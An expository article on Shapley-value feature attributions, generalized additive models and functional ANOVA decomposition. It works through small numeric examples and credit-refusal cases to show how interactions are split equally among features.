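# Shapley values, functional decomposition and feature interactions

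## Feature attributions, Shapley values and additive models

Shapley values are a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who produced it. Machine learning researchers use them to divide a single prediction among the model's input variables, or features. The result is a feature attribution, one number per feature, positive where the feature raises the prediction and negative where it lowers it. Statisticians have an older way to get similar information. They build the model as a sum of simple functions, one for each feature, and each function's value is that feature's contribution. Both approaches run into difficulty when features interact, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

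### A declined loan application

Lending is one area where such numbers are useful. A bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank declines applicants whose probability is above some threshold. In the United States, the bank must then give the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this requirement as a test case for explanation methods.

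In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) explain why a model declined an applicant by comparing that applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the features. The score is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of default, since lenders typically fit their models on that scale. If the model is a sum of one function of income and one function of credit history, the division is simple because each feature accounts for the change in its own function. A product term such as 4x1x2 makes the division harder, because the change in the product depends on both features.

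Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation (the applicant has drawn most of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Correcting either one removes the whole increase. We could therefore reasonably attribute the full 4 to the short history, or just as reasonably to utilisation, but doing both would attribute a total of 8 when the increase is only 4. For the shares to add up, we need a convention for allocating the joint effect.

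### The value function

Shapley's rule needs a value function v(S), which assigns a number to every set S of players, so it does not apply to a model directly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. For a model, the players are the features, and v(S) represents the model's output for a particular prediction when only the features in S are known.

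The analogy is imperfect because a company can open with half its staff, but most models cannot run on half their inputs, so someone has to choose how to fill in the missing ones. Three conventions are common, and a small model shows how much their results can differ. The model is f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, where each feature equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and we want to explain the prediction at (1, 1), where f = 7. We need to find v({1}), the value when we know only that x1 = 1.

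A baseline value function takes the values of absent features from one fixed reference input. With the baseline (−1, −1), v({1}) = f(1, −1) = −3. In the credit example the baseline is the approved applicant, and the choice of that applicant matters a good deal. Nair and colleagues discuss both typical approved values and the approved point nearest to the declined one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval threshold better suits the purpose of the notice. An all-zero baseline is often less neutral than it looks. Chen, Covert and colleagues compare two equivalent models that differ only in how they code gender. For the same man, gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if male is coded as 1.

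An interventional value function averages the model's output over the absent features, drawing them from their own joint distribution regardless of the known features' values. Here x2 is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so v({1}) = (7 − 3)/2 = 2. Averaging baseline attributions over many baselines drawn from the data gives the same Shapley values, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the term "random baseline". Other writers use "marginal". The intervention changes only the model's inputs, not the applicant's actual circumstances.

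An observational (or conditional) value function averages over the absent features given the known ones. Suppose x2 agrees with x1 in three cases out of four. Then knowing that x1 = 1 makes x2 = 1 more likely, and v({1}) = 3/4 × 7 + 1/4 × (−3) = 4.5. If the features are independent, x1 gives no information about x2, and the observational value equals the interventional value of 2.

For the same model, input and known feature, different value functions can give −3, 2 or 4.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure. Researchers still disagree about which form of value function suits correlated features.

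### Averaging over orders of arrival

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953. Players arrive one at a time, and the rule credits each with the change in v when they arrive. This change depends on the order, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. For the small model with independent features and the interventional value function, the inputs are v(∅) = 0 (the average prediction, since nothing is known), v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 7.

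| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| x2, then x1 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 |

Whichever feature is added second gets the whole interaction term, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. Likewise, in the credit example, the first factor added contributes nothing and the second contributes 4, so each gets 2 on average.

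With d features there are d! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φ_i = sum, over all sets S without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, and the second is what i adds to S. With three features, feature 1 comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, second after feature 2 in one, and second after feature 3 in one. Its weights are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) picture the three-feature calculation for a single baseline as a cube. The cube's eight corners are inputs that take each feature's value from either the case being explained or the baseline, and each term of the formula compares two neighbouring corners.

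Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable convention among many. The usual argument for it is that no other rule has all four of the following properties, or axioms:

- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two. The same holds for multiplication by a constant.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
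- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅). Under the interventional and observational forms this is the prediction minus the average prediction; in the table, 4 + 3 = 7 − 0.

The uniqueness theorem determines one set of attributions for each value function, but not which value function to use. In the small model, switching to the baseline (−1, −1) changes the attributions from 4 and 3 to 4 and 2, which now add up to 7 − 1 = 6, and both sets satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" in this setting. That seems too strong, since the theorem does determine how to average once the value function is chosen, but they are right that it cannot decide between two value functions. Efficiency does not help with that choice either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted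 Credit Models* (2026), which applies baseline Shapley values to loan refusals, points out that shares can add up exactly to the gap between two applicants without showing that the reference applicant was suitable.

The axioms constrain the value function v rather than the model itself. Under an observational value function, a feature the model does not use can still change v because it carries information about features the model does use. It can then receive credit without violating the dummy axiom.

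### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for Shapley values applied to a model's prediction. The attributions add up to the difference between that prediction and a base value, the average prediction. Others had already used Shapley values in this way, but Lundberg and Lee argued that six existing explanation methods all had the same form, a constant plus one number per feature, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three requirements. The constant and the feature numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their software package, shap, became the best-known tool for computing these attributions.

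The name "SHAP values" refers to two different quantities, which causes confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational value function. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they suggested treating the features as independent for computation, which turns the observational value function into the interventional one. As Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Lundberg and Lee's popular KernelSHAP algorithm approximates interventional values. Approximation is hard to avoid with either value function, because a model with 30 features has more than a billion feature sets.

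For linear models, interventional Shapley values can be computed without approximation. If f = b + w1x1 + … + wdxd, the value for feature i is w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), the weight times the difference between the feature and its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) uses the example f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 with all means at zero. At the point (1, 1, 1), the attributions equal the coefficients 1, 2 and 3.

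### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the sum of a linear model and drops the straight lines:

f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

Each f_i is a shape function, a curve of whatever form the data support. For example, risk might fall steeply with income up to some level and then stay flat, which no single weight could express. The word "generalized" refers to a link function between this sum and the quantity of interest. In a default model the link is usually the log-odds, so contributions add on the log-odds scale rather than as probabilities. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who introduced these models in the 1980s, used smooth curves called splines; later researchers have used small decision trees and neural networks. Lenders already know the idea from the additive scorecard, in which each characteristic earns the applicant a number of points.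 *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats GAMs as models of this kind.

Many real patterns do not fit a sum of one-feature curves. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore define a GAM of order n, a sum of functions that each depend on at most n features. The individual functions are the components of the model, and f_S denotes the one that depends on the features in S. The order of a model is the size of its largest interaction. So 2x1 + x2 has order 1, and adding 4x1x2 raises the order to 2. Adding one more term gives

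f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 + 6x1x2x3x4

and the order jumps to 4, although no component involves exactly three features. At (1, 1, 1, 1) this four-feature model equals 13, and its average is 0 when the features are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2.

People regard low-order GAMs as readable because they can plot them. In a model of order 1, each feature appears in a single term, so one curve shows everything that feature does for every applicant, and d curves show the entire model. Order 2 adds functions of two features, which fit on a heatmap, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) reserves the term "functional transparency" for sums of one-feature and two-feature functions. Bordt and von Luxburg report that many researchers accept order 3 as well. Terms of higher order are hard to plot, and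 there are soon too many to inspect. A model with 30 features already has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples. Every function of d features is a GAM of order d, so at that order being a GAM places no restriction on the model.

The plotted curves of an additive model may not be a good guide to the data. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge caution in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. One minor problem is that adding a constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Centring each function so that it averages zero removes that freedom. Correlated features cause more trouble. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, and fitted additive neural networks to different sets of features. The network with the right three features had a test error of 0.528, and another with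 feature 3 in place of feature 5 had 0.539, with run-to-run variation of about 0.01 in both. The second network's curves describe that network correctly, but they would mislead a reader about which features the outcome directly depended on.

### Two approaches that ought to be unrelated

Bordt and von Luxburg observe that research papers, book chapters and tutorials mostly treat explaining a finished model separately from building a readable one. They proved that for any GAM of order 1, the interventional Shapley values are the centred shape functions. In a linear model, for example, w_i(x_i − E[x_i]) is both the interventional Shapley value of feature i and the model's centred term for that feature. The definitions do not suggest this link, because computing Shapley values means evaluating the model at many inputs and averaging, without using its formula, and fitting a GAM involves no players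 or orders of arrival. For a model with interactions, the interventional Shapley values still derive from one particular way of splitting the model into components.

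## Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

A functional decomposition writes a model as a sum of components, one for each set of features:

f(x) = sum, over all sets S, of f_S(x_S)

Here x_S stands for the values of the features in S. The component for the empty set, f_∅, is a constant. A component with one feature is a main effect, and a component with two or more is an interaction effect. With d features there are 2^d components, though many may be zero. A decomposition always exists, since every model is a GAM of order d, but there are infinitely many to choose from.

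### One function, several decompositions

All four rows below are the same function, f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2.

| Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x1 | x2 | 4x1x2 |
| −3 | 2x1 | x2 | 4x1x2 + 3 |
| 0 | −2x1 | x2 | 4x1(x2 + 1) |
| −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4(x1 + 1/4)(x2 + 1/2) |

The second row moves a constant into the interaction. The third moves 4x1 into it, which changes the sign of x1's main effect. In the last row, neither feature has a main effect. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use rearrangements like these in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to argue that additive models with interactions can support contradictory interpretations of the same predictions.

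Centring the components is enough for a model made only of one-feature functions, but it does not help much here. If x1 and x2 are independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, every component in the third row already averages zero.

### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) picks out one decomposition by giving as much as possible to the smaller sets. For independent features, we build the components from the bottom up:

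- f_∅ is the average of f.
- f_1 is the average of f with x1 fixed, minus f_∅.
- f_12 is the average of f with x1 and x2 fixed, minus f_1, f_2 and f_∅.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) defines each component f_S as the average of f over the features outside S, minus the components of all smaller subsets of S. When S contains every feature, there is nothing left to average over, so the last component is whatever remains of f, and the components add up exactly to f. The averages are the interventional values v(S). For the two-feature model at (1, 1) they were 0, 2, 1 and 7, so the interaction there is 7 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 4.

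Components built this way satisfy a zero-average condition: the average of f_S over any one of its features, with the others fixed, is zero. We can check this for f_12 by averaging it over x2. The first term becomes the average of f with only x1 fixed, which is f_1 + f_∅. Subtracting f_1 and f_∅ leaves zero, and the remaining term, f_2, averages to zero. The component 4x1(x2 + 1) from the table violates the condition because its average over x2 is 4x1, which belongs in the main effect of x1.

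Only one decomposition can satisfy the condition. If a decomposition satisfies it, averaging f over all the features outside S removes every component that involves one of those features and leaves the sum of the components for S and its subsets. When S is empty, this gives f_∅. When S = {1}, it gives f_∅ + f_1, and subtracting f_∅ gives f_1. Repeating this for larger sets gives the remaining components, which are the same ones the recipe produces.

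The condition also makes any two different components orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. The two components depend on different sets of features, so at least one feature, say x2, is in one set and not the other. Because the features are independent, we can average the product over x2 first, with everything else fixed. The component without x2 does not change and the component with x2 averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero.

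The variance of f is the average of (f − f_∅)². Expanding the square gives the square of each component plus cross products, which all average to zero. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the variances of its components, which is why the decomposition is called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance).

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits the result for independent features to Wassily Hoeffding and Charles Stone. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948) studied the variance of statistics that average a function over selections from a sample. Stone's *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994) approximated regression functions by sums of functions that each take a limited number of variables, much like a GAM of order n. Sobol′ (2001) used the decomposition to measure how sensitive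 a mathematical model is to its inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1.

Features in real data are rarely independent. Herren and colleagues point out that the decomposition doesn't require them to be, as long as we compute the averages by drawing each feature separately, as if they were independent. Decompositions that account for the dependence satisfy only a weaker condition than full orthogonality.

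The components depend on the distribution of the features as well as on the formula. Suppose the formula stays the same but x2 now equals +1 with probability 3/4, still independently of x1. The average of x2 is then 1/2, so averaging 4x1x2 over x2 gives 2x1. This term is added to the main effect of x1, which doubles from 2x1 to 4x1, and the interaction becomes 4x1(x2 − 1/2).

### A four-feature example

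Each term of the earlier four-feature model,

f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 + 6x1x2x3x4

is a multiple of a product of features, and the features are independent and average zero. Averaging a term over any feature in it, with the others fixed, therefore gives zero. The four terms satisfy the zero-average condition, and since only one decomposition does, they are the functional ANOVA components. The other 12 of the 16 possible components, including the constant, are zero.

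| Component | Value at (1, 1, 1, 1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4x1x2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6x1x2x3x4 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 13 | 57 |

Features 3 and 4 have no main effects, but they can strongly affect the prediction. Changing x3 from 1 to −1 at (1, 1, 1, 1) lowers the prediction from 13 to 1. A main effect of zero means only that the feature makes no difference on average, and here the increases and decreases cancel. The four-way interaction accounts for 36/57 of the variance, or about 63%.

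### Purification

Software that fits models with interactions may return components that do not satisfy the zero-average condition. Lengerich and colleagues call an interaction pure if functions of fewer features cannot explain any of its variance. Their purification algorithm converts the components of a tree-based model into pure ones. Trees suit the method because their output is constant over ranges of feature values, so we can store each component as a table.

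For an interaction between two features, the algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row of the table and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature. It then does the same with the columns. Predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from the interaction is added to a main effect.

We can try this on the earlier credit example, in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Suppose half of all applicants have each factor, independently. We start with the whole effect in the interaction table and no main effects:

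| | Low utilisation | High utilisation | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short history | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Subtracting the row averages turns the bottom row into −2 and 2, and gives history a main effect of 0 if long and 2 if short. The column averages are now −1 and 1. Subtracting those gives utilisation a main effect of −1 if low and 1 if high, and leaves this interaction:

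| | Low utilisation | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 1 | −1 |
| Short history | −1 | 1 |

The main effect of history still averages 1, so we move that 1 to the constant, and the main effect becomes −1 for a long history and 1 for a short one. For an applicant with both factors, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. For an applicant with a short history but not the other factor, they add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

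History has a main effect even though a short history does nothing by itself. Half of the applicants with a short history also have high utilisation, so applicants with a short history have log-odds 2 higher on average than those with a long history. A main effect in functional ANOVA is an average of this kind, not the effect of a feature acting alone.

If either factor alone were enough to raise the log-odds by 4, the main effects would be the same, but the constant would be 3 and every entry in the interaction table would change sign. By the formulas in Lengerich and colleagues' paper, the interactions in logical AND and OR have equal size and opposite signs, although the paper describes them as identical.

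One pass over the rows and columns is enough when the features are independent. When they are correlated, correcting the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the remaining averages halves at every step. For models with interactions among more than two features, the algorithm starts with the highest order and works down, because correcting a three-feature table can change the two-feature tables.

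Purification can considerably change how a fitted model is interpreted. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an artefact that purification removed. On data from COMPAS, a recidivism score that guides bail decisions, many main effects taken directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those from purified models with pairwise interactions. The changes were often smaller for models fitted by estimating main effects before interactions.

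Lengerich and colleagues also re-examined a simulation study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which had suggested that random forests (averages of many decision trees) are poor at learning interactions. After purification, four of the five simulated models had interactions of the same size, and the fifth had none. But the main effects were three times as large in the model labelled "synergistic" as in the one labelled "interaction only". On this reading, the forests were better at finding interactions between features that also had strong main effects, a more optimistic conclusion than the original.

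### Interaction and correlation

An interaction is a failure of additivity in the function. In f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, for example, raising x1 from −1 to 1 increases the output by 12 if x2 = 1 and decreases it by 4 if x2 = −1. People often confuse interaction with correlation, which is a relation between the features themselves and doesn't depend on any model.

Interaction and correlation can each occur without the other. The function 2x1 + x2 has no interaction however strongly its features are correlated, and x1x2 has one even if its features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues work out the components of a linear function of two correlated features. The interaction component is zero with interventional averages, which ignore the correlation. Conditional averages produce a nonzero interaction component that comes entirely from the correlation.

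### The scale of the output

Whether a model has an interaction also depends on the scale of its output. Suppose an applicant with no risk factors has log-odds of default of −4, and each of two risk factors adds 2. The model is additive on the log-odds scale. In probabilities, the risk is 1.8% with neither factor, 11.9% with one and 50% with both. The first factor adds about 10 percentage points and the second adds about 38, so the factors interact on the probability scale.

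The interaction can also be negative. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) gives the example of a logistic model with log-odds 5 + 3x1 + 3x2, where each feature is +1 or −1. The interaction coefficient on the probability scale is about −0.18. When either feature equals 1, the probability is already above 99%, so the other feature can barely raise it.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) shows that a treatment with a constant effect on the log-odds must change absolute risk by different amounts in different patients. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) discusses how an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another, even when both scales are based on the same probabilities. If an exposure raises risk from 10% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another, it doubles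 the risk in both, so there is no interaction in the risk ratio. But the risk rises by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so there is an interaction in the risk difference.

A change of scale can therefore remove an interaction. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 outcomes whose logarithm is x1 + x2 plus random noise. The interaction between x1 and x2 is significant in a regression of the outcome itself but not in a regression of its logarithm, where the coefficient is −0.018 with a standard error of 0.031.

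*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. It warns against choosing an obscure scale just for this purpose. A cube root, for example, might remove an interaction, but it is hard to interpret unless the outcome is something like a volume. Not every interaction is removable. An increasing transformation cannot turn an increase into a decrease, so it cannot remove the interaction in 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, where x1 raises or lowers the output depending on x2.

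A credit model may thus have some interactions in the probability of default that are absent from the log-odds. Nair and colleagues divided up the log-odds, and that choice also determined which interactions they had to divide.

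## How Shapley values divide interactions equally among features

The Shapley value of a feature is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The feature gets half of each two-feature interaction, a third of each three-feature interaction, and so on. We saw this for 4x1x2, where averaging over the two orders of arrival gave each feature 2. To prove it for any number of features, we first split the value function v into parts, much as functional ANOVA splits a model.

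### Dividends

For a single prediction, the dividend of a set S, written m(S), is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. For the smallest sets:

- m(∅) = v(∅)
- m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)
- m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

In the last line, v({1}) and v({2}) both include v(∅). Subtracting both removes it twice, so we add it back once. Larger sets need more corrections of this kind, with signs that alternate with the size of the subset. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula:

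m(S) = sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L)

For the four-feature model at (1, 1, 1, 1), with the interventional value function, the full set has the value 13. The four sets of three features have values 7, 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 17. The values of the six pairs add up to 13, those of the single features add up to 3, and v(∅) is 0. The dividend of the full set is therefore 13 − 17 + 13 − 3 + 0 = 6, which is the value of 6x1x2x3x4 at this point.

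Möbius inversion takes us back from the dividends to the value function:

v(U) = sum, over all subsets T of U, of m(T)

To see why, we can replace each m(T) with its definition. Each v(V) then appears once for every set T that contains V and lies within U, with a plus sign if T has an even number of features beyond those in V and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If V is smaller than U, we can pick one feature that is in U but not in V and pair the sets T that differ only in that feature. The two sets in each pair give v(V) opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If V is U itself, there is only one such T, and v(U) remains.

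Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) use this cancellation in their proof in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*. The result is an equivalence, as Gevaert and Saeys (2024) note in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, although textbooks usually state only one direction. If we start with arbitrary numbers m(S) and add them up to get v, the inclusion-exclusion formula returns the original numbers.

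### From value functions to decompositions and back

A dividend is a number for one prediction, so the dividends of features 1 and 2 form a component function f_12 only if they are the same for every input with the same x1 and x2. Bordt and von Luxburg give the condition under which this holds, which they call subset-compliance. A value function is subset-compliant if v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S, and v(all features) = f(x).

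The dividend of S uses only v(S) and the values of its smaller subsets, so under this condition it depends only on the features in S. By Möbius inversion, the dividends of all sets add up to v(all features), which is f(x). The dividends are therefore the components of a decomposition of f that Bordt and von Luxburg call the Shapley-GAM.

The interventional and observational value functions are both subset-compliant, and so is any fixed baseline. The option from the lending example that compares each declined applicant with the nearest approved point is not. That point depends on all of the applicant's features, so v({history}) depends on income and utilisation too. The dividends still add up to the score for each applicant, but two applicants with the same credit history can have different dividends for history alone, so we can't plot that dividend as a curve against credit history.

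Conversely, any decomposition of f defines a value function, where v(S) is the sum of the components for S and all its subsets. This value function is subset-compliant, and its dividends are the original components. Subset-compliant value functions and decompositions therefore correspond one to one, so choosing a value function amounts to choosing a decomposition. Gevaert and Saeys extend this link to attribution methods that work by removing features, even if they don't use Shapley values.

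### The equal-division formula

We can now state the main result. If the f_S are the components of the Shapley-GAM, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = sum, over all sets S containing i, of f_S(x_S) / |S|

The proof in *PDD-SHAP* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2022) splits v into simple games, one for each component. The game for S pays f_S if all the features in S are present and nothing otherwise. The four properties of Shapley values determine how to divide the payment:

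- A feature outside S never changes the payment, so by the dummy property it gets zero.
- Take two features in S, and any set that contains neither. Adding just one of them leaves the other missing, so the game still pays nothing. The two features add the same amount, zero, and by symmetry they get equal shares.
- By efficiency, the shares add up to f_S, so each of the |S| features in S gets f_S / |S|.

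By Möbius inversion, v is the sum of these games and the constant v(∅), to which no feature contributes. Because the Shapley value is linear, a feature's Shapley value in v is the sum of its shares in these games, which gives the formula.

The same argument shows why no other rule has all four properties. The properties determine each feature's share in every simple game, and every value function is a sum of simple games and a constant.

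We can also get the formula from the orders of arrival. In the game for S, the member of S that arrives last gets the whole value. Each member is last in 1/|S| of the orders, so its average share is 1/|S|. Herren and colleagues instead insert the components into the original formula for three features, whose weights for feature 1 are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The main effect f_1 appears in all four terms, with total weight 1. The interaction f_12 appears only in the two terms where feature 2 is already present, with total weight 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. The three-way interaction appears only in the last term, with weight 1/3.

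For the four-feature example at (1, 1, 1, 1), the shares are:

| Feature | Main effect | Share of 4x1x2 | Share of 6x1x2x3x4 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

Features 3 and 4 get credit only through the four-way interaction. If x3 changes to −1, that interaction becomes −6, and the Shapley value of x1 falls from 5.5 to 2.5, although x1 and its main effect of 2 have not changed.

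The formula also shows how the choice of decomposition affects the Shapley values. The four rows below each decompose f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, and the last column gives the values at (1, 1).

| Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x1 | x2 | 4x1x2 | 4 and 3 |
| 1 | −2(x1 + 1) | −3(x2 + 1) | 4(x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) | 4 and 2 |
| 0 | −2x1 | x2 | 4x1(x2 + 1) | 2 and 5 |
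| −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4(x1 + 1/4)(x2 + 1/2) | 3.75 and 3.75 |

The first row is the functional ANOVA decomposition, which corresponds to the interventional value function when the features are independent. The second row comes from the baseline (−1, −1), and each component is zero whenever one of that component's features equals its baseline value. At (1, 1), the main effects in the second row are −4 and −6 and the interaction is 16. Adding half the interaction to each main effect gives Shapley values of −4 + 8 = 4 and −6 + 8 = 2, as we found earlier. x1 has the same Shapley value in both rows, even though its main effects have opposite signs.

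### Marginal identification and partial dependence plots

With correlated features, the interventional Shapley values still come from a single decomposition, but it lacks some properties of functional ANOVA. Hiabu and colleagues describe it by a condition they call the marginal identification. Averaging the model over any set of features, drawn from their joint distribution, must leave exactly the sum of the components that involve none of those features.

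Equivalently, the components that do involve those features must together average to zero. Functional ANOVA requires each of these components to average to zero separately. With independent features, the two conditions give the same decomposition. Hiabu and colleagues prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies the marginal identification, however the features are correlated, and that its components are the dividends of the interventional value function.

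They give the example f = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the components are:

- constant: 0.6
- main effect of x1: x1 − 0.6
- main effect of x2: x2 − 0.6
- interaction: 2x1x2 + 0.6

Averaging over x1 turns its main effect into −0.6 and the interaction into 0.6. Neither is zero, but their sum is.

Partial dependence plots, introduced by Jerome Friedman in 2001, come from the same decomposition and are among the most common ways to picture a fitted model. To draw one for x1, we fix x1 at some value, average the model's output over the other features, and repeat for other values of x1. The height of the curve is the interventional v({1}), so by Möbius inversion it is the constant plus the main effect of x1. Here the curve is 0.6 + (x1 − 0.6) = x1. A partial dependence plot for two features shows the sum of the constant,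 both main effects and the interaction between the two features.

Partial dependence plots and interventional Shapley values therefore use the same components, but the plot for x1 leaves out every interaction, while the Shapley value includes a share of each one that involves x1. In the four-feature example, the plot for x3 is flat at zero, but its Shapley value at (1, 1, 1, 1) is 1.5.

A feature's share of an interaction can also cancel its main effect. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7 in the correlated example, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. Half the interaction is −0.4, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. Hiabu and colleagues call this "quite misleading", because x1 clearly affects the output. The problem comes from adding parts with opposite signs into one number, so dividing the interaction unequally would not prevent it in general.

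The decomposition also allows a feature to be removed after training by dropping every component that involves it, which is the same as averaging the model over that feature. Hiabu and colleagues tried this on simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, and the salary was one unit per weekly hour plus 20 units for men. The median gap between men's and women's predicted salaries was 29.79. Refitting the model without sex didn't change the gap, because a person's sex could be almost fully inferred from working hours. Dropping the components that involve sex reduced it to 10.57, close to the 10 units that come from the difference in hours. Their method assumes that sex influences hours and not the reverse, and that the part of the gap due to hours is acceptable. The second assumption is a judgement about fairness and can't be tested with data.

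### Earlier versions of the result

The mathematics is much older than its use in machine learning. Hiabu and colleagues trace the dividend to John Harsanyi's 1963 work on bargaining and the general form of Möbius inversion to Gian-Carlo Rota's 1964 work in combinatorics. They model their proof of equal division on a lemma in the 1953 paper that introduced the Shapley value. Bordt and von Luxburg find the formula for a single value function in Michel Grabisch's 1997 paper *K-order additive discrete fuzzy measures and their representation*.

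Art Owen brought the idea to statistics in *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value* (2014), where he divided the variance of a function among its inputs. He defined the value of a set of inputs as the total variance of the components that use only those inputs. In the four-feature example, the component variances are 4, 1, 16 and 36. Feature 1 gets 4 + 16/2 + 36/4 = 21, feature 2 gets 18, and features 3 and 4 get 9 each, for a total of 57. Gevaert and Saeys noticed that Owen's proof uses no special property of variances. If we replace each component's variance with the component's value at one input point, the same proof gives the formula for a single prediction.

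Thomas Keevers derived a version for individual predictions in 2020, and Gevaert and Saeys, Hiabu and colleagues, Bordt and von Luxburg, and Herren and Hahn published related results in 2022. Some early accounts were unclear about the role of independence. Herren and colleagues explain in their 2026 revision that their earlier versions did not distinguish between two claims: Shapley values always divide dividends equally, but the dividends are functional ANOVA components only if the features are independent.

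### Is an equal split justified?

The proof depends on symmetry, which is a fairness requirement rather than a finding about the model. We can check that the four-way interaction contributes 6 to the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1), but no test of the model could show that 1.5 of the 6 belongs to x3.

The best argument for equal shares is that the value function gives no reason to prefer any others. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, considers a game that pays 1 if everyone takes part and 0 otherwise. As with the two risk factors in the earlier credit example, each player could claim the whole payment, and the players differ only in name. An unequal split would have to rely on information from outside the game. A lender free to choose the shares could also shift the blame for a refusal from one feature to another.

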